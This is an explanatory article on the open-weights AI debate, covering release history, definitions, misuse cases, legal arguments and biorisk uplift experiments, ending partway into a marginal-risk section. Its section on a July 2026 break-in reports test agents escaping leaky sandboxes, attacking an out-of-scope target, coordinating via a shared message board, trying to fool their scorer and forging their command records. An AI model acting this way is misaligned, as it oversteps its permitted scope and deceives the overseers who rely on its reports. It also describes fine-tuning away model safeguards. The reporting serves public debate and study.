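# The open-source and open-weights AI movement: arguments, champions and critics

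## How releasing a model's weights became a dispute, 2019 to 2023

The open-weights movement is a loose group of researchers, companies, foundations and investors who want AI developers to publish their models for anyone to download, and who think critics exaggerate the danger. Its best-known advocates are Meta, the owner of Facebook; Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist; Hugging Face, which hosts models for download; Mozilla, the foundation behind Firefox; and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Critics, including safety researchers and legislators, argue that a developer who publishes a capable model gives up all control over its use. Both sides have money at stake. Hugging Face's business depends on downloadable models, and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from models that customers can reach only as a service.

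### Weights and the open-source label

A modern AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text or produces images well. This can cost many millions of dollars, but the result is a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own or its partners' servers and sells the model's answers. It can log or refuse requests and cut off customers. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), users can run an open-weight model on their own machines for the price of hardware and electricity or choose among competing hosts, and they can fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour) without handing their data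 to anyone. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but the developer supervises it.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that downloadable models are hard to track for misuse and that their users can more easily disable controls such as content filters. Developers also cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive message board. The block did not affect existing copies of the model, which people had already downloaded more than a thousand times, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

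Open-source AI requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that keeps the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the weights, the code for training and running the model, and "data information", meaning an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The release-candidate text of *The Open Source AI Definition* applied the rule to individual parts too, so nobody could call weights "open source" without the data information and code behind them.

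The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI makes publishing the training data optional, which was its most contested choice. The initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* defended this by arguing that privacy law, copyright and other rights make it risky to distribute large datasets across borders, and that requiring it would put open projects at a disadvantage to secretive ones. Some advocates of openness replied that nobody can fully reproduce or check a system without the data. The initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* answered that their rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) found the definition most useful for settling what is *not* open source, and considered the data question unresolved. The compromise lets developers withhold data that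 some research needs. To study how a model memorises and forgets facts, researchers inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2. They could do so because Ai2 had published the full dataset and the intermediate versions of the model.

Meta's Llama models, which the company has called open source since 2023, fail the definition on both licensing and training data. Open-source licences may not discriminate against groups of people or fields of work. Under the Llama 2 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, and nobody could use the model's outputs to improve a rival language model. Meta also barred uses in fields such as critical infrastructure, and in later licences it withheld its multimodal models from people and companies in the European Union. Capacity's *Show Your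 Training Data* pointed out that Meta does not disclose what it trained Llama on. Meta replied that no single definition of open-source AI exists.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) accused Meta of "openwashing", which means presenting something as open when it is not. The internet-policy scholar Michelle Thorne coined the word in 2009, on the model of "greenwashing". Calling a model open helps a company attract engineers and customers. The charge applies well beyond Meta, because most of what people call open-source AI is open-weight AI with varying amounts of documentation. A better licence does not change that. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that five of the ten most-used open models carry an OSI-approved licence, but cautions that this does not make them open-source AI.

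### Between closed and open

Developers also have choices short of publishing everything. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on release policy at OpenAI before joining Hugging Face, arranged them in February 2023 as a gradient with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at its first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or selected results | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Smaller or restricted versions first, the rest later | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
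| Hosted | A website or app for typing requests | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Further down the table, outsiders can audit and study more of a model, but the developer can prevent less of what they do with it. Solaiman also found that models were usually open until GPT-2, after which large companies increasingly closed their strongest models and small organisations founded on openness supplied most of the open ones.

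Her later work with colleagues, *Beyond Release* (2025), separates release from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness for the task. The gap between the two has widened as models have grown. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a home graphics card holds. Anyone may download such a model, but most people will use it through a hosting company, which can again monitor use and refuse requests.

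### GPT-2 and the experiment in waiting

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, had learned to predict the next word from eight million web pages, and could continue a prompt for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not publish the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI released only a version with 124 million weights and called the decision an experiment. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that delay would at least give the field time to discuss what to publish.

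CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers suspected OpenAI was withholding the model as a publicity stunt and thought this damaged norms of openness, while people in AI policy mostly approved. The digital-rights group EFF objected less to the withholding than to OpenAI's unsupported hints of danger.

In May OpenAI began releasing in stages the model it had refused to release in full. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, and let outside partners test the larger versions early. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, describes the intervals as time to weigh risks and benefits at each size. OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many others could already train a model as capable. This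 is an early case of reasoning from marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, trained a copy in about a week on computers that Google lent him. He promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but kept it private after talks with OpenAI and others. Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, published theirs. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of computing and argued that OpenAI's strategy only made sense if replication was hard. Hugging Face, later a champion of open release, decided that spring not to release the large GPT-2 model.

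When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but research had shown the potential for it. In one test at Cornell University, 72% of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had picked the samples. OpenAI reported that the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, a gap small enough to favour publishing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

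The lack of evidence of misuse proves little. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and the model was poorly suited to fraud because it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Critics who had accused OpenAI of hype still felt vindicated. It is clearer that withholding a model of this size kept an equivalent from being published by outsiders for about six months.

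### EleutherAI's case for copying

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the far larger successor to GPT-2, only through an API. That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up EleutherAI, a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord, to replicate the model in the open. They published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte training dataset, and then the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. In early 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights, using computers supplied by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later told the US Senate that the founders believed OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the technology's limits and biases.

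EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued for release on safety grounds. It said that researchers need a model's weights to understand what happens inside it, and that some behaviour worth studying appears only in large models. Because GPT-3 had existed for some time without catastrophe, EleutherAI considered models of that scale safe enough to study, and thought they should be studied before more dangerous ones arrived. It also considered secrecy futile, since OpenAI's paper had shown that such a model could be built by scaling up a known design, and well-funded actors were already doing so. It described disinformation as an old problem that called for countermeasures, like image manipulation when Photoshop appeared.

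*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) argued that opponents of release wanted others not to use large models but did not propose to give them up themselves. EleutherAI considered the governments and companies able to train such models far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. The paper also cited seven studies of language models' limits and ethics that earlier public releases had made possible.

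Those studies show that access produces research, but not that the research prevents harm. Later experiments address that question more directly. The argument from futility holds only for states and large companies, which can pay for training, because a free download also serves people who could never have spent $50,000, let alone millions. EleutherAI's best argument depends on a similar model already existing, and the group accepted that this limited what it could release. It would not release a model of unprecedented size, say a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. Many later advocates dropped that reservation. EleutherAI now works on safeguards for open-weight models that fine-tuning does not remove.

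### Stable Diffusion and the Eshoo letter

Until 2022 the feared harms were mostly hypothetical. On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. The company had planned a staged release, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days after that version opened. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a model of a few gigabytes that needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so an ordinary gaming computer could run it. The company included a licence that required lawful and ethical use, and a filter for unwanted images that users could adjust. CSET singled the model out from its rivals because its weights were open and it ran on cheap home hardware.

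Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to the White House that September. She reported images of beaten Asian women and pornography depicting real people, and warned that users were probably making sexual images of minors on their own computers, where nobody could count them. Anyone could remove the filter. She asked the national security adviser and the White House science office to consider export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Eshoo did not oppose wider access as such, and in the same letter she promoted a public research cloud. She also suspected Stability AI of a commercial motive because it was raising capital.

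Ryan Khurana, who worked for a company that sold generative AI, soon replied in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He compared the model to Photoshop and the internet, and argued that the law should punish people who do illegal things with a general tool, not restrict the tool itself. He added that the First Amendment protects much repugnant speech, and that open image models also help people build detectors.

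No export control on Stable Diffusion followed, but Eshoo's worst prediction came true. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, studied an abusers' forum. Stable Diffusion was the only AI product discussed there, according to the IWF's technology chief, quoted in Telegraph.ng's *AI-created child sexual abuse images ‘threaten to overwhelm internet’*. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-made abuse images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year.

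Those totals cover all kinds of AI tools, including closed ones, and remain a small share of the abuse material the charity handles. The method shows the link to open weights most clearly. With low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power, an offender can train a small add-on from 20 to 30 pictures of a particular child in as little as 15 minutes. The add-on works only with a base model's weights, runs offline, and is hard to remove from circulation. IWF analysts found 202 such custom models on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Khurana's proposal to punish users afterwards depends on police being able to find them.

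In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found thousands of suspected abuse images in LAION, the index used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It could run that search because LAION was public; outsiders cannot search a secret dataset. Fortune (2024), covering the prosecution of a man over AI-made images of minors, reported that Stability AI said in its defence that it "did not approve the release" of an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. The US Commerce Department did use export controls in June 2026, but on two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) reports that four legislators asked what legal authority the department had for this.

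### From the LLaMA leak to Llama 2

Meta at first tried a compromise: in February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. Solaiman had warned that month that such restrictions are unreliable, because one approved user can pass the files to anybody. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Hobbyists soon had the smallest version running on laptops, and a Stanford team fine-tuned it into a chat assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600. Meta sent takedown notices and defended its policy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

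In June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They feared that LLaMA would be used for spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed these risks before the release. Their letter said that ChatGPT had refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA had written it. The letter was comparing a finished product with a raw model that Meta had not trained to refuse, and a swindler could easily write one such note without AI. The senators had a stronger case about the scale of possible abuse and about Meta's inability to recall the model. Nobody could log what the holders of the leaked files did with them, so neither Meta nor its critics could establish how much harm resulted.

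Six weeks later, on 18 July 2023, Meta dropped its gated access and released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion weights, for research and, within the limits of its licence, commercial use. This time it included chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests, although anyone with the weights could train them to stop refusing. Microsoft joined as a partner, and Zuckerberg presented open release as Meta's strategy. The strategy served the company's own interests, and Meta later retreated from it. One of the richest companies in the world was now paying for the models of a movement that had relied largely on volunteers, start-ups and borrowed computers.

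## The case for open models since 2023, and the replies to it

Llama 2 brought the movement money and a much larger audience, and the movement's supporters began to make bigger claims. EleutherAI had mainly wanted researchers to be able to study large models. In June 2026, Yann LeCun told a United Nations conference that democracy and human rights were at stake.

### LeCun's argument for a shared platform

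LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the United Nations transcript of his speech, he predicted that people will soon get almost all their information through AI assistants. Many people already ask a chatbot instead of looking for a primary source. He then argued that every AI system is biased, and that if a handful of companies on the American West Coast and in China supply everyone's assistants, their biases will threaten linguistic and cultural diversity and political debate. People therefore need many different assistants, just as they need more than one newspaper. Most countries lack the money or experts to train a competitive language model, so LeCun concluded that they need a shared open one, which each can fine-tune for its own languages and values.

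The last step of LeCun's argument is its weakest. Closed companies also compete with one another, and a government can bargain with them for a version of their models that suits its citizens. Fine-tuning may change a model less than LeCun assumes, and some of the evidence for this comes from a project he advises.

That project, Tapestry, belongs to the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta founded in December 2023. The coalition now has more than 200 member organisations, and an IBM executive chairs it. The AI Alliance launched Tapestry in spring 2026 and made LeCun its chief science advisor. Each partner trains a copy of a common model on its own computers and sends back only the updated weights, so nobody has to hand over sensitive data. The project merges these weights into a base model that every partner may adapt. LeCun told the UN that he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in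 the idea and failed.

In a first trial, which ended in September 2026, organisations in three countries trained shared models this way. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports several difficulties. When the sites merged their weights half as often, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site, which had better hardware than the Australian one, finished early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. Further training on material from particular cultures changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. If the same is true of larger models, a country could adapt a shared model and still find the original's biases in most of the model's behaviour.

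The alliance plans a small model by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale attempt from summer 2027, if it can get the computers and funding. LeCun's argument depends on that attempt succeeding, because he expects people to use the best system available. Another speaker at the conference, Sergio Gago of the software company Cloudera, doubted that weights alone make a country independent if the model still relies on another firm's proprietary cloud and data formats.

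### Hinton, Bengio and the danger of extinction

A shared platform is a good idea only if publishing powerful models is safe. LeCun has long been sure that it is. In 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (Axios, 2026), he warns that such talk makes some teenagers depressed.

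LeCun argued at the UN that language models rarely provide information that a library could not, and that making a biological weapon takes much more than a recipe. A model that finds security holes helps defenders as well as attackers, and he is certain that the defenders are stronger. He granted that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", because users can always find a prompt that defeats their training, but he thinks they are not smart enough for this to matter much. He thinks human-level AI is years or perhaps decades away and will need a different design, which his new company, AMI Labs, is developing. Such a system would predict the results of its possible actions and choose those that meet its objective, within limits built into the selection process. He added that this depends on the system having an accurate picture of the world.

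He also made an exception for mathematics and coding, where he said language models can invent new things because a computer can check the results. This weakens his case, since breaking into computer systems, one of the dangers he dismisses, is largely a coding problem.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He argues that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek more control, and that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. He thinks LeCun gives enormous weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of equally qualified experts.

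According to Fortune (2025), Bengio replied that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it is unacceptable, and he expected major risks within five to ten years, possibly sooner. His argument does not depend on who is right about the odds, so it is a good answer to "zero", but it does not settle what to do about open models. LeCun believes the larger danger is a few companies controlling everyone's information, and a policy that reduces one risk could increase the other. Bengio also worries about what profit-seeking AI companies will do, and LeCun's answer to that is again open platforms.

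Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the claim that defenders will win. In a post Anthropic published in July 2026, he worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute. He wants tests before release to settle the question. LeCun's reasoning fits software better, since a defender can repair a program in hours.

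### What the Hugging Face break-in showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. LeCun had "zero concerns" about it. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed OpenAI's sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

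He was right about the sandboxes. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but they all used a software store that did not separate its users. Some 1,200 of them used it as a message board. Agents had already gained administrator access to the store in June. OpenAI wiped it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks had no permitted solution, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

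LeCun was wrong about the instructions. OpenAI had told the agents to attack their assigned targets through one specified weakness and warned that any other method would count as failure. Hugging Face was not a target, and the agents recognised that attacking it was out of scope, but about 700 attacked it anyway. Most were trying to find out how the test scored them so that they could fool the scorer. Some also worked out how to falsify the record of their own commands, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small trial forgeries.

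LeCun could reply that the agents were following instructions from each other. Some did take assignments over the message board, and OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in certain settings. But if that explains their behavior, requests from other machines overrode rules that people had set, which is not reassuring. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to an OpenAI model that made mistakes, so the details are less certain than the numbers make them seem. They did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse.

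OpenAI's agents were pursuing a passing score, and nothing in the transcripts suggests a wish to take over the world. But they treated the rules about method as an obstacle to their objective, which is relevant to LeCun's own remedy, a system that "can do nothing but fulfill this objective". LeCun would build the rules into the machine instead of writing them in a prompt. That may work better, but he told the UN that it will take months or years to find out whether his design succeeds.

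The break-in partly supports both sides of the dispute over open weights. The models belonged to OpenAI, a closed developer, and most were copies of one it had never released, so secrecy did not prevent the break-in. Hugging Face also used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself. Afterwards, however, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, which nobody can do to a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

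### Meta's reasons and its retreat

Mark Zuckerberg's reasons for open release came more from Meta's experience with Apple than from concern for democracy. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, his essay published with the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, he complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and said he did not want to depend on a competitor again. He argued that if outside developers adopted Llama, they would improve it and write tools for it, and Meta would benefit, as it had saved billions by publishing its data-centre designs. Giving the model away cost Meta relatively little because, unlike OpenAI, it did not rely on selling access to models.

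He separated the risk of accidents from the risk of deliberate misuse. He thought open models should cause fewer accidents because many people can examine them. Large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off misuse by individuals and small groups, as long as everyone had models of a similar generation. He argued that keeping models closed would not stop hostile states, because their spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

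The comparison with open-source software makes Llama sound more open than it is. Anyone can read a program's source code, but Meta did not publish Llama's training data, and the model's weights are billions of numbers that are very hard to inspect. Having more computing power than an attacker also does not help much against a biological virus. Closed models may be stolen, but a theft would give the model to one government rather than to everybody, as a release does.

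Zuckerberg's business reasons applied only while Meta had little to gain from keeping its models closed. In July 2025, after Llama 4 had a disappointing reception, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. According to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he thought the company was too focused on short-term gains and on catching up with ChatGPT and its rivals. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private.

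Meta has since partly returned to open releases. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced downloadable weights on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, and Meta says it can run on a high-end Apple desktop computer. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons. Meta's policy now resembles the one its critics used to recommend, which was to publish a capable model and hold back the best one. Outsiders cannot tell whether security or money weighed more in that choice.

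### Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz

Other advocates of openness have different goals from Meta's, and from each other's. Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, as governments gathered in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. LeCun and many academics and activists signed it. The signers accepted that people can abuse open models, but pointed out that people can abuse closed ones too. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. In 2025 Mozilla wrote to EU leaders in support of open-source AI, which it sees as a way for Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers.

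Hugging Face argues for open models mostly on scientific grounds. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2023 that open science prevents "black box" systems and makes companies more accountable. The company had already helped organise BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that more than a thousand researchers built on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022. The researchers documented the training data and wrote a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. That restriction means the model is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's standard, but Hugging Face was evidently willing to give up some openness for the sake of responsibility.

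Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is most concerned with start-ups. In November 2023 the firm and a group of founders and researchers, including LeCun, wrote to President Biden about his new executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. They objected that the order defined these models too broadly and that small companies could not meet requirements designed for large ones. The next month a16z led an investment in Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models. In 2024 a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which promised political support to candidates who favour start-ups. The agenda also covers taxes and cryptocurrency, and a16z also invests in closed AI companies, including OpenAI.

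A rule requiring every developer to describe its training data would divide these allies. It would give Mozilla and Hugging Face much of the accountability they ask for, but a16z would see it as another cost for its companies. LeCun wants governments to take an active role, and has asked them to give universities and companies incentives to join Tapestry.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

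All of these groups fear rules that established firms shape for their own benefit. The accusation of regulatory capture spread after May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. That October LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would benefit their own companies. While still at Meta, LeCun also suggested, according to The Decoder, that Amodei warns about powerful AI and still builds it because he is either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or has a "huge superiority complex". In November 2026 LeCun wrote that "Dario's spiel since GPT-2 has always been about hyping the dangers" so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei would stay in control. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist'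 in Open-Weights Feud*, adds that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, and that each customer who adopts an open model is one fewer for Anthropic's models.

That is a strong commercial interest, but it does not prove that Amodei is insincere. Bengio runs a non-profit and Hinton has no AI company, and they share many of his fears. Amodei's warnings have also hurt his business. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* count in which Anthropic used words about risk, regulation and restrictions eight times as often as OpenAI. Critics believe this helped cause the June export controls on its newest models. LeCun condemned those controls too, so his objection to restrictions is not just hostility to Anthropic. In his July post, Amodei denied ever asking for a ban on open weights and called open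 models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would shield companies like his from competition without stopping any criminals.

The claim about effect is much stronger, and it can be true even if no one is lying. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, with exemptions for weaker ones. But the same test can affect open developers more. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can monitor users and block requests, while the developer of an open model may have to withhold it. Amodei also proposes keeping advanced chips from China and stopping Chinese firms from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). He says these measures apply whether or not a company publishes its weights, but in practice they would slow several of the companies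 whose open models compete most closely with Anthropic's. The measures may be justified on national security grounds and still benefit Anthropic.

Anthropic has achieved little regulatory capture so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's latest proposals in December. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, mocks them as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The camps have also become less clearly divided. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) noted that OpenAI signed an industry letter defending open weights in July 2026 and Anthropic did not.

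Companies that gain from open models lobby at least as hard. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suspects those who warn of it of "ulterior reasons", according to Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). In 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). LeCun's own company raised about €1 billion on the theory that today's language models are a dead end. Nearly everyone in this dispute has a financial interest, so that alone is not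 enough to discredit an argument.

### Are weights speech?

Some American advocates argue that the First Amendment bars the government from restricting the publication of weights at all. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The US government classed such programs as munitions and required a licence to export them, which included posting them online. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licence rule was therefore an unlawful restraint on speech. The precedent is weaker than its reputation suggests, because the judges stressed that they were not protecting all software, and the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and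 the rehearing never produced a decision.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in 2024 that the reasoning does not carry over to weights. A programmer can read source code and learn how its author solved a problem. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or reads them to find out what someone else thinks. Weights are instructions for a machine, not expression between people. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, do learn from weights, but they learn about the model, much as a biologist learns about a cell.

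LeCun's favourite comparison, between limits on AI and early bans on the printing press, suggests another argument, because a press is a tool for speech rather than a message. American courts give such tools some protection. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. This argument avoids Rozenshtein's objection, but it would probably still allow a narrow rule aimed at hacking or biological weapons rather than at anybody's opinions.

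A February 2026 ruling makes the broad claim harder to defend. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printed guns, had challenged a New Jersey law against distributing such files. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to treat all code as protected speech. It held that protection depends on what the particular code expresses and how people use it, and that the company had not shown enough about its files. Under this approach, a developer seeking protection for a set of weights would have to show what they communicate, and to whom.

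No appeals court has decided whether model weights count as speech. If they do, judges will have to choose between the strict test for rules that block publication in advance and the more lenient one that an appeals court applied in 2001 to a program for copying DVDs. Under either test, the government would need evidence that releasing a model does real harm, and courts have not decided how much evidence would be enough.

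## Experiments on whether open release adds danger, 2023 to 2026

Evidence about the harm open models do has to come largely from experiments, because nobody can monitor how people use a model they have downloaded. The first experiments tested whether a model without safeguards would help someone plan mass murder. Later ones also measured how much of that help people could get without the model.

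### What a developer gives up

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the safety researchers' case. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, monitor their use or keep the safeguards on them. The developer also cannot make people install a safer version, which criminals have good reason to refuse. Volunteers often make open-source software safer after publication by finding and repairing its faults. Seger and colleagues doubted that models would benefit as much, because their flaws take a long time to investigate and often have no simple repair.

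They thought open release had done more good than harm up to then, and that existing models had arguably not reached the level at which extreme risks begin. They expected some models to reach it soon, and wanted developers to release those in stages or let selected researchers study them. Losing control of a harmless model matters little, so their argument depends on what a particular model can do.

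### The pandemic study and its missing comparison

A group led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, used Llama 2 to test whether open release adds danger (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*). The researchers asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, to pose as terrorists and look for a way to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus that would probably fail to spread today because people have some immunity to it. The participants typed openly malicious requests into Meta's chat version of Llama 2 and into a copy without its safeguards, which had cost about $200 to produce. They could also search the web.

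The altered copy almost always tried to help, whereas Meta's version almost always refused. No participant obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, but one came very close, and several learned that the plan was feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. The altered model supplied the missing information when the researchers themselves asked for it. It also invented references and facts, which wasted much of the participants' time.

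The experiment had no group that used only the internet, so it shows that a model without safeguards will help users, but not that they get further than they would with a search engine. Gopal and colleagues accepted that the information was available elsewhere, but replied that people use language models because the models make difficult material easier to find and understand. That is plausible, but measuring how much easier requires a comparison group.

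In a January 2024 study, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 improved average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a larger difference in a small trial of its Claude Opus 4 model. People with the model scored 63% on a written plan, against 25% for people with only the internet.

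Making a weapon takes practical skill as well as a written plan. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that required similar skills. Of those who could use leading AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out either no effect or a substantial one. These studies tested closed models much weaker than those of 2026. An open model with the same abilities would give the same help, and no developer could see who was asking for it.

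### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the complaint about missing comparisons into a general method for assessing marginal risk. A US federal report on open weights used the same idea that July. The method has six steps, and one of their examples was the use of open models to find security holes in software:

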